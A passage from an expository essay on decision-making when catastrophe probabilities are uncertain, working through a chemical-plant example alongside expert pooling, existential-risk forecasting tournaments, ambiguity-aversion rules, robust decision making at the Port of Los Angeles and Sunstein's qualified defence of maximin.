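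One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. This is true of middling estimates, but if the stated figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that no argument is free of doubt, so the method would rule out everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments by people who have the same training and rely on the same theory are rarely that independent.

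The correction matters much less for ordinary hazards. Suppose the plant's 0.2% estimate comes from the fault tree, and the true figure is 10% if the tree is wrong about the power supply. The protective system is then worth its cost only if the chance of that mistake is above about 18%. An electrician could probably check whether the tree is wrong about the power supply.

### The Large Hadron Collider

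Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. A 2008 analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments against this, each designed to hold if the one before it failed. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and any harm would already have come from natural collisions caused by cosmic rays. If they were stable and uncharged, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

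Ord and colleagues praise this design but say that it still leaves some chance of error. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider. Ord and colleagues doubted that the safety argument's chance of being flawed was much below 1 in 1,000, since physicists had missed a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider. Even if the chance was only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

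The conclusion depends on P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is admittedly the hardest term to estimate. Finding a mistake in the safety analysis would only return people to what they had other reasons to believe, because the mistake would not be evidence that the collider was dangerous. A physicist who thought a disaster had a one in a million chance even if the report were flawed would get 0.65 expected deaths, far below the limit. But that physicist would need a reason for the one in a million that did not depend on the flawed argument, and nobody can check that figure against a record. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but gave no probability of disaster. The formula shows that their conclusion leaves out the chance that their argument is wrong.

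### Picking the winner picks the overestimates

Ord and colleagues' correction raises estimates that are suspiciously low, but estimates that make one measure look better than all the others need to be lowered. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

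Suppose three safety measures each have a true net benefit of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of the three estimates will be about $8.5 million on average, because it is the one with the largest positive error. With 30 measures, it will be around $20 million, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overestimate shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the measure with the highest estimate is then more often the one that is actually best.

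As the options' true values move further apart, the expected disappointment (the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate) shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they write that a consultant had pointed out an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment was 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. The main conclusion survived, but the figure in the peer-reviewed paper was less than half the correct value.

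Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. If both the true benefits and the errors follow a normal distribution, this gives the shrinkage formula:

adjusted benefit = m + w × (V − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

V is the estimated benefit, and m is the average true benefit of comparable measures. τ is the standard deviation of those true benefits, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. When the estimate is accurate, its weight w is close to 1 and the adjustment hardly changes it. A very noisy estimate has a w close to 0, so the adjusted value is close to m.

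Suppose comparable measures prevent $15 million of harm a year on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The plant's managers are choosing between two that cost $20 million each:

| | Estimated benefit (V) | Error in estimate (σ) | Weight (w) | Adjusted benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | $50 million | $20 million | 0.2 | $22 million |
| Measure B | $30 million | $5 million | 0.8 | $27 million |

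B is the better choice after the adjustment, although A looked much better before it. If both estimates were equally noisy, the formula would lower them without changing their order, though either could still fall below the cost of its measure.

The adjustment depends heavily on m and τ. If comparable measures prevented only $10 million on average, A's adjusted benefit would be $18 million, less than its cost. Managers buying ordinary safety equipment can take m and τ from past projects, but a new hazard has no obvious comparison group. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), who work on online experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that such methods are sensitive to the starting assumptions, arguably most of all when someone has selected the results. *Valuing Winners* (2026), also about experiments, finds that the best correction depends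 on whether the decision-maker wants to predict what the chosen option will deliver or to limit the regret of choosing badly.

A sceptic who uses the optimizer's curse to dismiss a high estimate therefore has to show that the estimate was selected for being high, and has to justify the size of the correction. The plant's 10% figure would be suspect if the managers had kept hiring experts until one supported the purchase, but not merely because it is the highest of three.

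### Combining experts who disagree

If the managers keep all three estimates, the way they combine them decides the case.

| Method | Combined probability | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | +$17 million |
| Geometric mean | 1.3% | −$7 million |
| Median | 1% | −$10 million |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three estimates divided by three. The geometric mean is the cube root of their product, so it averages them in terms of ratios. The median is the middle estimate.

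If the managers think that exactly one expert is right and that each is equally likely to be, the expected-loss rule requires the arithmetic mean of the estimates. The system's average net benefit across the three estimates is then about $17 million a year, the same as at a probability of 3.7%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) derives the same rule from probability theory. Averaging is correct when the uncertainty is about which expert, model or interpretation applies.

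It can be wrong when each expert has a different piece of the evidence, because the managers then want the probability that someone with all the pieces would reach. Tammet and colleagues show that the right method in that case is to multiply odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), provided that the experts started from the same probability, interpreted their evidence correctly and had independent evidence. Suppose all three started at 1%. The first expert's evidence cut the odds to about a fifth, the second's left them unchanged, and the third's raised them elevenfold. Together the evidence gives about 2.2%, just enough to justify the system. If all three had started at 2%, the same estimates would combine to about 0.5%, because the second expert's 1% would then be reassuring evidence as well.

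The geometric mean has a similar defence. For rare events, it is almost the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence. This is reasonable if the experts have all seen much the same evidence, since multiplying their odds would count that evidence several times. But the result is the estimate of an imaginary expert with average evidence, and it doesn't give the expected loss for someone unsure which of the real experts to believe.

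The choice of method for combining forecasts matters most for rare events. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes three hypothetical hurricane models that give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. Their arithmetic mean is 35%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 31%. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% have an arithmetic mean of 25%, but averaging the log-odds gives about 3%.

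The geometric mean is also vulnerable to very low estimates, and the arithmetic mean to very high ones. If the plant's most optimistic expert said one in a million instead of 0.2%, the geometric mean would fall from 1.3% to 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. If that expert said zero, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others said. The 10% estimate supplies almost nine-tenths of the arithmetic mean. The median resists both extremes, but it ignores how bad things are if the pessimist is right, and the expected-loss rule depends mostly on that.

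Some forecasting researchers make the combined forecast more extreme than the average, on the grounds that each person has only part of the evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the right adjustment is smaller when forecasters share information, and that the combined forecast should sometimes be less extreme than the average. The usual formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it lowers the estimates for rare hazards. Multiplying the plant's average log-odds by 1.5 would lower the combined probability from 1.3% to about 0.15%. A rule that works for questions near 50% may not be safe for a hazard whose normal rate is far lower.

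For the plant, the arithmetic mean is the best default, but it makes the strong assumption that all three experts deserve equal trust. If the managers split the remaining weight equally between the other two experts, the system is worth its cost as long as the third expert's 10% estimate gets at least 15% of the weight. The decision then depends on whether the third expert deserves that much, which a record of past accuracy would help the managers judge.

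### A tournament between experts and forecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The institute paid participants for accuracy and persuasive arguments, and they spent months debating in teams.

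In this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, the institute reports. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI, for which Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, lists these medians:

| Harm caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
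|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction is about 8 times the superforecasters' by 2100 and 200 times by 2030. Calculating expected loss requires each group's mean, which is higher than the median if a few people give very high answers. Despite the gap, both groups said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks.

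Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in the debate. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing evidence impartially, and easier to explain if participants were seeking support for their existing beliefs on questions where being wrong would not embarrass them for decades. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave practical reasons as well, such as slow replies in written threads and the many hours the work demanded.

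The experts may not represent their fields either. According to figures that readers quoted under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. People who already worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend months discussing it.

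Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The best predictors tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them may already have known each other's views.

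The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that can be scored so far. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Over all 38 questions the groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming current trends would continue.

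The AI results give some reason to trust the experts more about how fast the technology will develop. They are weaker evidence that the experts are right about its danger, because someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk, so past accuracy helps little in deciding how much weight to give each group.

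The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which supports combining forecasts in some way. But the median's accuracy on questions about hydrogen prices doesn't make it the right estimate for a rare disaster, where most of the expected loss may come from the highest estimates. Weighting the two groups' medians equally gives an arithmetic mean of 1.7% and a geometric mean of 1.1% for the probability of extinction by 2100. For 2030, the arithmetic mean is about seven times the geometric mean.

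### Estimating harms from frontier AI

Forecasters can also break the question into steps, as a fault tree does, instead of giving a single number. Hadshar cites an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith of the risk that AI systems will seek power in ways that do great damage by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant kind of system, 80% that they would have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems would then cause damage on the scale of $1 trillion. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps, and the product is about 14%. Readers can see which step they disagree with, but modest errors multiply here too. If each figure were a fifth too high, the product would be about twice the correct value.

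Carlsmith's method also requires someone to have thought of the route to disaster. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that thinking of these routes is the main obstacle to estimating the risks of frontier AI (the most capable systems). Doctors who test a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts of frontier AI may not have imagined the harms whose probabilities they need to estimate. An estimate based only on past events gives these harms no weight.

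Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary. Both groups would repeat the work so that, over time, fewer possible disasters remain unimagined. The mathematical model behind the proposal assumes that catastrophes arrive at random and cause losses of random size. In its simplest form, the expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, adding imagined events gives better estimates than using the historical record alone. They also expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters would have to put a number on each frightening story.

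One recommendation is to keep the scenario writers and the underwriters independent of each other. This seems wise because a vivid, detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the story less likely.

Their precedent comes from the US terrorism insurance programme, which in 2024 asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The programme specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, but did not ask how likely the attack was. Underwriters could probably estimate the loss from a well-described AI scenario in the same way, which would be enough to calculate a break-even probability. To estimate the actual probability, they would have to judge events with no record, as the tournament's participants did.

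## Which rule should decide when no single probability can be defended?

At the experts' average estimate of 3.7%, the protective system is worth its cost, but to average the estimates, the managers must know how much weight each expert deserves. If they can't defend any weights, they know only that the yearly probability of an accident is between 0.2% and 10%. Decision theorists call this ambiguity and have proposed several rules for choosing under it.

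### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown mixture. A player draws one ball and can bet $100 on red or $100 on black. Most people choose red. The player then chooses between winning if the ball is red or yellow and winning if it is black or yellow. Most people now choose black or yellow, because they know exactly 60 balls would win.

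No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red in the first bet should think that fewer than 30 balls are black. Yellow wins either way in the second bet, so someone who prefers to bet on black or yellow should think that more than 30 are black. People who choose this way seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds.

The expected-loss rule does not allow for that preference. It treats a hazard whose probability is estimated at 3.7% from decades of records exactly like one that three experts put at 0.2%, 1% and 10%, because those three estimates, weighted equally, average about 3.7%. Many economists think the rule is right and Ellsberg's players are making a mistake. Others think the players' preference is reasonable and have built rules that allow for it.

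### Discarding the options that always lose

Decision-makers can rule out some options without settling on a probability. Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, show this with a case from Sweden, where people found marmorkrebs in 2012. This invasive crayfish reproduces by cloning and can bring new diseases to native species. Environmental managers had six options, ranging from doing nothing to draining the water and adding a biocide.

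Nobody knew whether any of the crayfish had survived the winter. Sahlin and colleagues let the initial probability that some had survived range from 10% to 90%. Experts thought that if any crayfish were there, trial fishing would have a 10% to 50% chance of detecting them. The fishing found none. Updating the whole range on that result gives a probability of about 5% to 89% that crayfish were still there, so the range is about as wide as before.

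Sahlin and colleagues also used ranges for how much the managers cared about cost and environmental damage. Some options did badly across these ranges, including dredging the drained site, with or without a biocide. The experts had judged the biocide certain to work, but the damage it would do outweighed that benefit. The managers did nothing, and nobody had reported another marmorkrebs in Sweden by the time of the study.

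At the chemical plant, this test would eliminate a rival system that cost $30 million a year and removed only 40% of the risk, since the original system costs less and removes more of the risk. It doesn't settle the choice between the original system and no system, because each is better at some probabilities in the range.

### Acting on the worst estimate

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, known as maxmin expected utility, that explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn. A decision-maker who follows it works out each option's expected result under every probability in the set, and chooses the option whose worst expected result is highest. They would bet on red rather than black, because 30 balls are red and there might be no black ones. They would also bet on black or yellow rather than red or yellow, because 60 balls are black or yellow and only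 30 might be red or yellow.

The plant's expected yearly loss is p × $2 billion without the system and $20 million plus p × $1 billion with it. Both losses are largest when p is at the top of its range.

| | Expected loss at 0.2% | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | $4 million | $200 million |
| With the system | $22 million | $120 million |

The managers compare $120 million with $200 million and buy the system. When a measure reduces a hazard, as here, the rule has the same effect as using only the highest estimate, so the other two experts don't influence the decision. The managers would pay up to $100 million a year for the system. If a fourth expert joined and estimated 20%, that limit would double.

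In practice, it can be hard to say where a range should end. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for coastal planners, who often design for a worst case. The highest projections for 2100 have varied greatly between assessments because scientists disagree about future emissions, the values to use in their models and how ice sheets behave. Guidance issued by California in 2010 gave an upper figure of 1.76 metres. A study of how fast glaciers can move gave 2.0 metres, which Sriver and colleagues raised to 2.5 to allow for ocean warming and local currents. A port that planned for the worst case could defend any of these figures, but it could be overconfident if the figure was too low or waste money if it was too high.

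The rule does not always favour precaution either. Suppose the managers are also unsure how well the system works, and think it could remove anything from 5% to 95% of the risk. In the worst case, the hazard has a 10% probability and the system removes only 5% of the risk, so the expected loss with the system is $210 million. That is more than the $200 million without it, so under the same rule they should not buy it.

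### Minimax regret

Under the worst-case rule, the managers ignore what they would waste if the hazard turned out to be small. Minimax regret accounts for both this waste and the harm from doing too little. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has since applied it to many questions of public policy. An option's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best option at that probability. The managers find each option's largest possible regret and choose the option for which it is smallest.

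If they buy the system and the true probability is 0.2%, they spend $20 million to prevent $2 million of harm, so their regret is $18 million. If they don't buy it and the true probability is 10%, they save $20 million but fail to prevent $100 million of harm, so their regret is $80 million. They buy the system because that choice has the smaller maximum regret.

The general result takes only a few steps. Let the range run from a low estimate, a, to a high one, b, with the break-even probability p* between them. Since C equals r × L × p*, the two largest regrets are

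- r × L × (p* − a) if they buy, and
- r × L × (b − p*) if they don't.

Buying has the smaller regret when p* − a is less than b − p*, so the managers should buy exactly when the break-even probability p* is below (a + b)/2, the midpoint of the range. At the plant, p* is 2%, well below the midpoint of 5.1%, so they should buy the system. The same would be true at any price below $51 million.

Only the lowest and highest estimates therefore affect the result. The midpoint would be the same if the expert who said 1% had said 9%, or if a hundred more experts had agreed with either figure. In practice, the high estimate matters most when the range covers several orders of magnitude. Reducing the low estimate from 0.2% to zero moves the midpoint only from 5.1% to 5%, while raising the high estimate from 10% to 20% moves it to 10.1%.

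Hindsight here means learning the true probability of the accident, not whether it happened. Suppose a system would prevent the accident completely, and the managers measured regret by what actually happened. Their regret could reach $20 million if they bought the system, in a year when there would have been no accident anyway, and $1.98 billion if they didn't. They would therefore buy it even if the chance of an accident were one in a trillion.

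Manski has also pointed out that it may be better to mix options than to choose the same one for every case. Suppose a company owns 100 identical plants and can fit the system at any number of them. If it fits a fraction f, its largest regret per plant is f × $18 million if the hazard is low and (1 − f) × $80 million if it is high. The two are equal when f is 80/98, or about 82%. With 82 plants protected, the largest regret is about $15 million per plant, less than the $18 million from protecting them all. The expected-loss rule would never lead to this split, because at any single probability either every plant should have the system or none should.

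One objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between two others. Suppose the plant could buy a larger system that removes 80% of the risk for $45 million a year.

| | Expected loss at 0.2% | Expected loss at 10% | Largest regret if the plant must buy one | Largest regret if it may also do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | $4 million | $200 million | not allowed | $115 million |
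| Original system | $22 million | $120 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Larger system | $45.8 million | $85 million | $23.8 million | $41.8 million |

Under the regret rule, the managers choose the larger system if the law requires one of the two. If the law is repealed, they switch to the smaller one, even though they still don't want to do nothing. Doing nothing would be the cheapest choice if the hazard were low, so allowing it makes the larger system look more wasteful. A defender can reply that regret is supposed to depend on what else one could have done, but this dependence makes it easy for an official to influence the result by deciding which alternatives go into the analysis. The worst-case rule doesn't have this weakness, and it selects the larger system either way.

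### Smooth ambiguity aversion

Both rules discard everything between the ends of the range. In 2005 the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a rule that uses all the estimates. An option's value is

V = μ₁ × φ(U₁) + μ₂ × φ(U₂) + … ,

with one term for each estimate. U₁ is the option's expected utility if the first estimate is right, and μ₁ is the weight that the decision-maker gives that estimate. The function φ describes the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives the same choices as averaging the estimates. If φ bends downwards, a bad expected result counts for more than an equally large good one, so the decision-maker prefers options whose expected results don't depend much on who is right. As φ bends more and more sharply, the choices approach those of the worst-case rule.

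The plant's managers can get this effect simply by squaring each expected loss before averaging. If they give the 10% estimate some weight and split the rest equally between the other two estimates, the system is worth its cost when the 10% estimate has a weight of at least about 2%, instead of the 15% needed with an ordinary average.

The formula separates how uncertain the managers are from how much they mind that uncertainty, while the worst-case rule combines the two. Widening the range increases the uncertainty, and bending φ more increases their aversion to it. Managers who agree on the weights could still disagree about the system because some of them mind ambiguity more.

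However, the rule requires weights, and the managers turned to rules for ambiguity because they couldn't defend any weights. It also requires a φ, and no market or survey gives an obvious one for a public regulator the way wages give a value of a statistical life. Squaring the losses simplified the arithmetic, but a power of 1.5 would be just as reasonable and would give a different threshold. The rule is most useful when the managers have rough weights and want to know how much caution it would take to change their decision.

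### How much error can each choice survive?

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap decision theory, which starts with a loss that the decision-maker could tolerate. The analyst takes a best estimate of the hazard and works out, for each option, how wrong that estimate could be before the expected loss exceeds the tolerable one. The option that allows the larger error is more robust. Ecologists have proposed using the method to manage endangered species.

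The plant's two options survive the following probabilities.

| Tolerable expected loss per year | Highest probability without the system | Highest probability with the system |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 1.5% | 1% |
| $40 million | 2% | 2% |
| $60 million | 3% | 4% |
| $100 million | 5% | 8% |

The two robustness curves cross at a tolerable loss of $40 million a year, where either option keeps the loss tolerable up to the break-even probability of 2%. If the managers could tolerate a larger loss, buying the system is the more robust choice. If they could tolerate only $30 million, not buying is more robust, because the system's cost uses up most of that amount. If their best estimate of the probability is 1% and they could tolerate a loss of $100 million, the true probability could be eight times the estimate before the loss became intolerable with the system, but only five times without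 it.

Critics object to the starting estimate. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has argued that the method makes little sense for severe uncertainty, because it searches outwards from a guess that everyone admits may be far from the truth. In the table, the guess doesn't affect which option is more robust, since the analyst measures both from the same point. But the guess can matter a great deal when a second input is in doubt.

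Suppose the system may also be less effective than expected, and the analyst assumes that the hazard estimate is too low and the effectiveness estimate too high by the same factor. With a starting hazard estimate of 1% and a tolerable loss of $100 million, the loss stays tolerable for errors up to a factor of 5 without the system, but only 4.5 with it. With a starting estimate of 3%, the limits are about 1.7 without the system and 1.8 with it. In general, buying the system is more robust only when the starting estimate is above 2%, whatever loss the managers can tolerate. The method therefore gives the same answer as trusting the first estimate.

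### Robust decision making at the Port of Los Angeles

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed decision and calculate its costs and benefits under hundreds of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which the decision would be a mistake, and only then consider how likely those conditions are. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, argues that this lets people with different values and beliefs look for actions that remain sound under many of their views. He uses "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes.

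*Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller, 2012) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. The port's twenty container terminals are large steel and concrete docks about 2.8 metres above average sea level, with high-voltage cables running underneath. None had flooded in the previous few decades. But the port rarely rebuilds its terminals, and protecting one is much cheaper during a rebuild than at any other time. The port therefore had to decide whether to "harden" a terminal at its next upgrade, for instance by raising it and moving the cables.

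If the port doesn't harden a terminal and floods become too frequent, it has to rebuild early and loses the terminal's remaining value. As a fraction of the cost of an upgrade, hardening saves

e^(−dτ) × (N − τ)/N − h.

N is the number of years the terminal would otherwise last, τ is the number of years until flooding forces the rebuild, d is a discount rate of 5%, and h is the cost of hardening, which Lempert and colleagues first set at 1% of the cost of the upgrade. If a terminal would last 80 years and flooding forces a rebuild after 40, the port loses half the terminal's value. After discounting, that loss is about 6.8% of the cost of an upgrade, so hardening costs much less than the loss it prevents. If the floods come after 60 years instead, the discounted loss is about 1.2%, and hardening is barely worth its cost.

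The date of the floods depends on several things that nobody knows well. For the sea-level rise that comes from relatively familiar processes, such as the expansion of warming water, Lempert and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to two centuries of records. They used only ranges for the rest:

- a sudden acceleration, for example from melting ice sheets, which would add 0 to 30 millimetres a year and start between 2010 and 2100
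- an increase of up to 10% in the spread of hourly sea levels around the yearly average, because of stronger storms and other changes
- a terminal lifetime of 30 to 100 years
- a yearly chance of flooding of 5% to 50% before the port would rebuild.

They drew 500 combinations spread evenly over these ranges and, for each one, averaged the savings over 700 equally likely versions of the familiar part of sea-level rise. Hardening paid for itself in 173 combinations but not in the other 327. In a few, it saved up to twenty times its cost.

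A computer search then identified three conditions under which hardening usually paid. The sea rises rapidly and soon, with an acceleration of at least 14 millimetres a year if it begins in 2010 and more if it begins later. The terminal lasts more than 50 years, and the spread of hourly sea levels increases by more than about 3%. Hardening paid in 109 of the 113 combinations that met all three conditions, and those 109 were 63% of all the combinations in which it paid. The amount of flooding considered tolerable mattered little.

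Lempert and colleagues next calculated that hardening is worth its cost if there is at least a 7% chance that all three of the scenario's conditions hold. The scenario implies a sea-level rise of about 2 metres by 2100, at the high end of published projections. Two sets of projections gave the sea-level condition a probability of 14% and 16%. To reach the break-even point, the other two conditions would therefore need a combined probability of at least 44% to 50%, or about 67% each if they were equally likely and independent. No terminal at the port had ever lasted as long as the scenario required, and the required increase in the spread of sea levels was at the top of the range that the best available study supported. Lempert and colleagues concluded that the port could reasonably decline to harden the terminal even at 1% of the cost of the upgrade.

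They repeated the analysis for three other facilities, with a different assumed cost and different conditions for each.

| Facility | Height above average sea level | Assumed cost, as a share of the upgrade | Break-even probability of the scenario | Probability of its sea-level condition | Combined probability needed for the other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the terminals | 3.7 m | 0.1% | 11% | 14–16% | 69–79% |
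| Underside of the terminals | 2.8 m | 1% | 7% | 14–16% | 44–50% |
| Berths 206–209 | 2.3 m | 5% | 10% | 13–16% | 63–77% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges Crossing | 1.9 m | 25% | 14% | 34–35% | 40–41% |

The port estimated that hardening would cost about 25% of the cost of the upgrade at every facility. At that price, only hardening the crossing deserved serious consideration. For hardening to be worth considering elsewhere, its cost would have to fall by a factor of 5 at the berths, 25 under the terminals and 250 on top of them.

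The case for the crossing is stronger than it may appear from the table. Its scenario requires a lifetime of more than 30 years, which nearly every combination in the study meets, so the decision depends mainly on whether the spread of sea levels will grow by more than 2%. In a separate calculation, Lempert and colleagues treated every increase from zero to about 5% as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of an increase above 2% is about 62%, well above the 41% needed. The underside of the terminals has only a 38% chance of meeting its sea-level condition, which is too low even if the terminals are certain to last more than 50 years.

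That separate calculation was an ordinary probabilistic analysis of the underside of the terminals, with a distribution for every input except the lifetime. It led to the same recommendation, because the chance that hardening would be worth its cost was below 1% for lifetimes up to about 50 years and reached only 16% for a lifetime of 100 years. Sriver and colleagues defend robust decision making on the grounds that it shows which numbers the decision depends on. At the port, these were mostly the numbers scientists were least confident in, a fact that a single average would have hidden.

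The method still relies on probabilities. To calculate the 7%, Lempert and colleagues gave equal weight to all the combinations inside the scenario, and did the same for those outside it. Sriver and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold would be higher if the combinations with the largest savings were less likely than the others. The ranges matter too, because an analyst who had allowed accelerations of up to 60 millimetres a year would have found more combinations in which hardening paid. The port's managers could at least see where each of these judgements entered the analysis, and the conclusion for the terminals is not close at the port's own prices.

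### Sunstein's defence of maximin

Some writers would skip the calculation and avoid the worst possible outcome. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives a qualified defence of this rule, called maximin, for some regulation. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein distinguishes pure Knightian uncertainty from bounded uncertainty, in which the probability is known to lie within a range, as it is at the plant.

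He starts with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin made sense when people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept the worst results of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend precaution against climate change. He imagines a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot, and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, giving up a possible extra $50 to avoid being shot seems sensible.

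Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, since otherwise any invented catastrophe would justify any precaution. But Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low, so this condition still requires some knowledge of probability.

One objection Sunstein considers is that the rule is trivial, because anybody would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. He largely agrees, and says that real precautions rarely cost so little. Sharp cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty, and removing every worst case from artificial intelligence would sacrifice large gains in health and income.

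Since Rawls first wrote about maximin, economists have also objected that it requires infinite risk aversion, because it would reject near-certain great wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on probabilities that nobody has. But he accepts that the objection can succeed when uncertainty is bounded. If a catastrophe's probability is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, it is hard to defend letting that catastrophe alone decide the choice. He also accepts that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, which leaves few cases where maximin would apply.

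When no single probability can be defended, Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million, regulators following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, would ban it. Sunstein thinks that would probably be wrong. He also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability along with many serious harms that are up to 90% likely. If it spent heavily to remove even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address those harms.

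These questions bring his position close to minimax regret. For the plant, the system reduces the worst expected loss by $80 million, and the managers can waste at most $18 million on it. Neither figure requires a probability for each estimate, and comparing them is a rough version of the cost-benefit test Sunstein has in mind.

The original form of maximin would lead to a very different decision for the plant, because it compares worst outcomes rather than expected losses. The system halves the chance of the accident, but the accident can still happen. The worst outcome with the system is therefore a $2 billion accident after spending $20 million, which is slightly worse than the accident alone. Many safety measures only make the worst outcome less likely, and maximin can't justify those. It can justify only measures that remove the worst outcome or make it less severe.

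In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein describes the rule as generally a bad idea for regulation, because it is likely to reduce well-being, but attractive in certain conditions. He ends the 2024 essay by favouring strong protection when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is hard to reconcile with his own example of a society that spends so much on possible catastrophes that it can't deal with likely ones.

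### Is one averaged probability enough?

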